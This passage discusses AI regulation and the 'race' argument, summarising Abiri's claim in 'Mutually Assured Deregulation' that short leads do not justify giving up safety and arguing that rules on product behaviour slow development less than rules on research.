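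In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that leads in AI are too short to justify giving up safety for them, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He is responding to some opponents of regulation, who argue that any country that restrains its AI companies will lose a technological race. He also argues that well-designed rules need not slow innovation, though much of the research he cites for this concerns environmental regulation.

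AI spreads quickly, which makes a lead less valuable but also means that a foreign product without the restriction may soon be good enough to attract users. The race argument is weaker against rules on what a product may do for the public than against rules on research, because a company can stop its product from undressing people in photographs and still train its next model as quickly as before.
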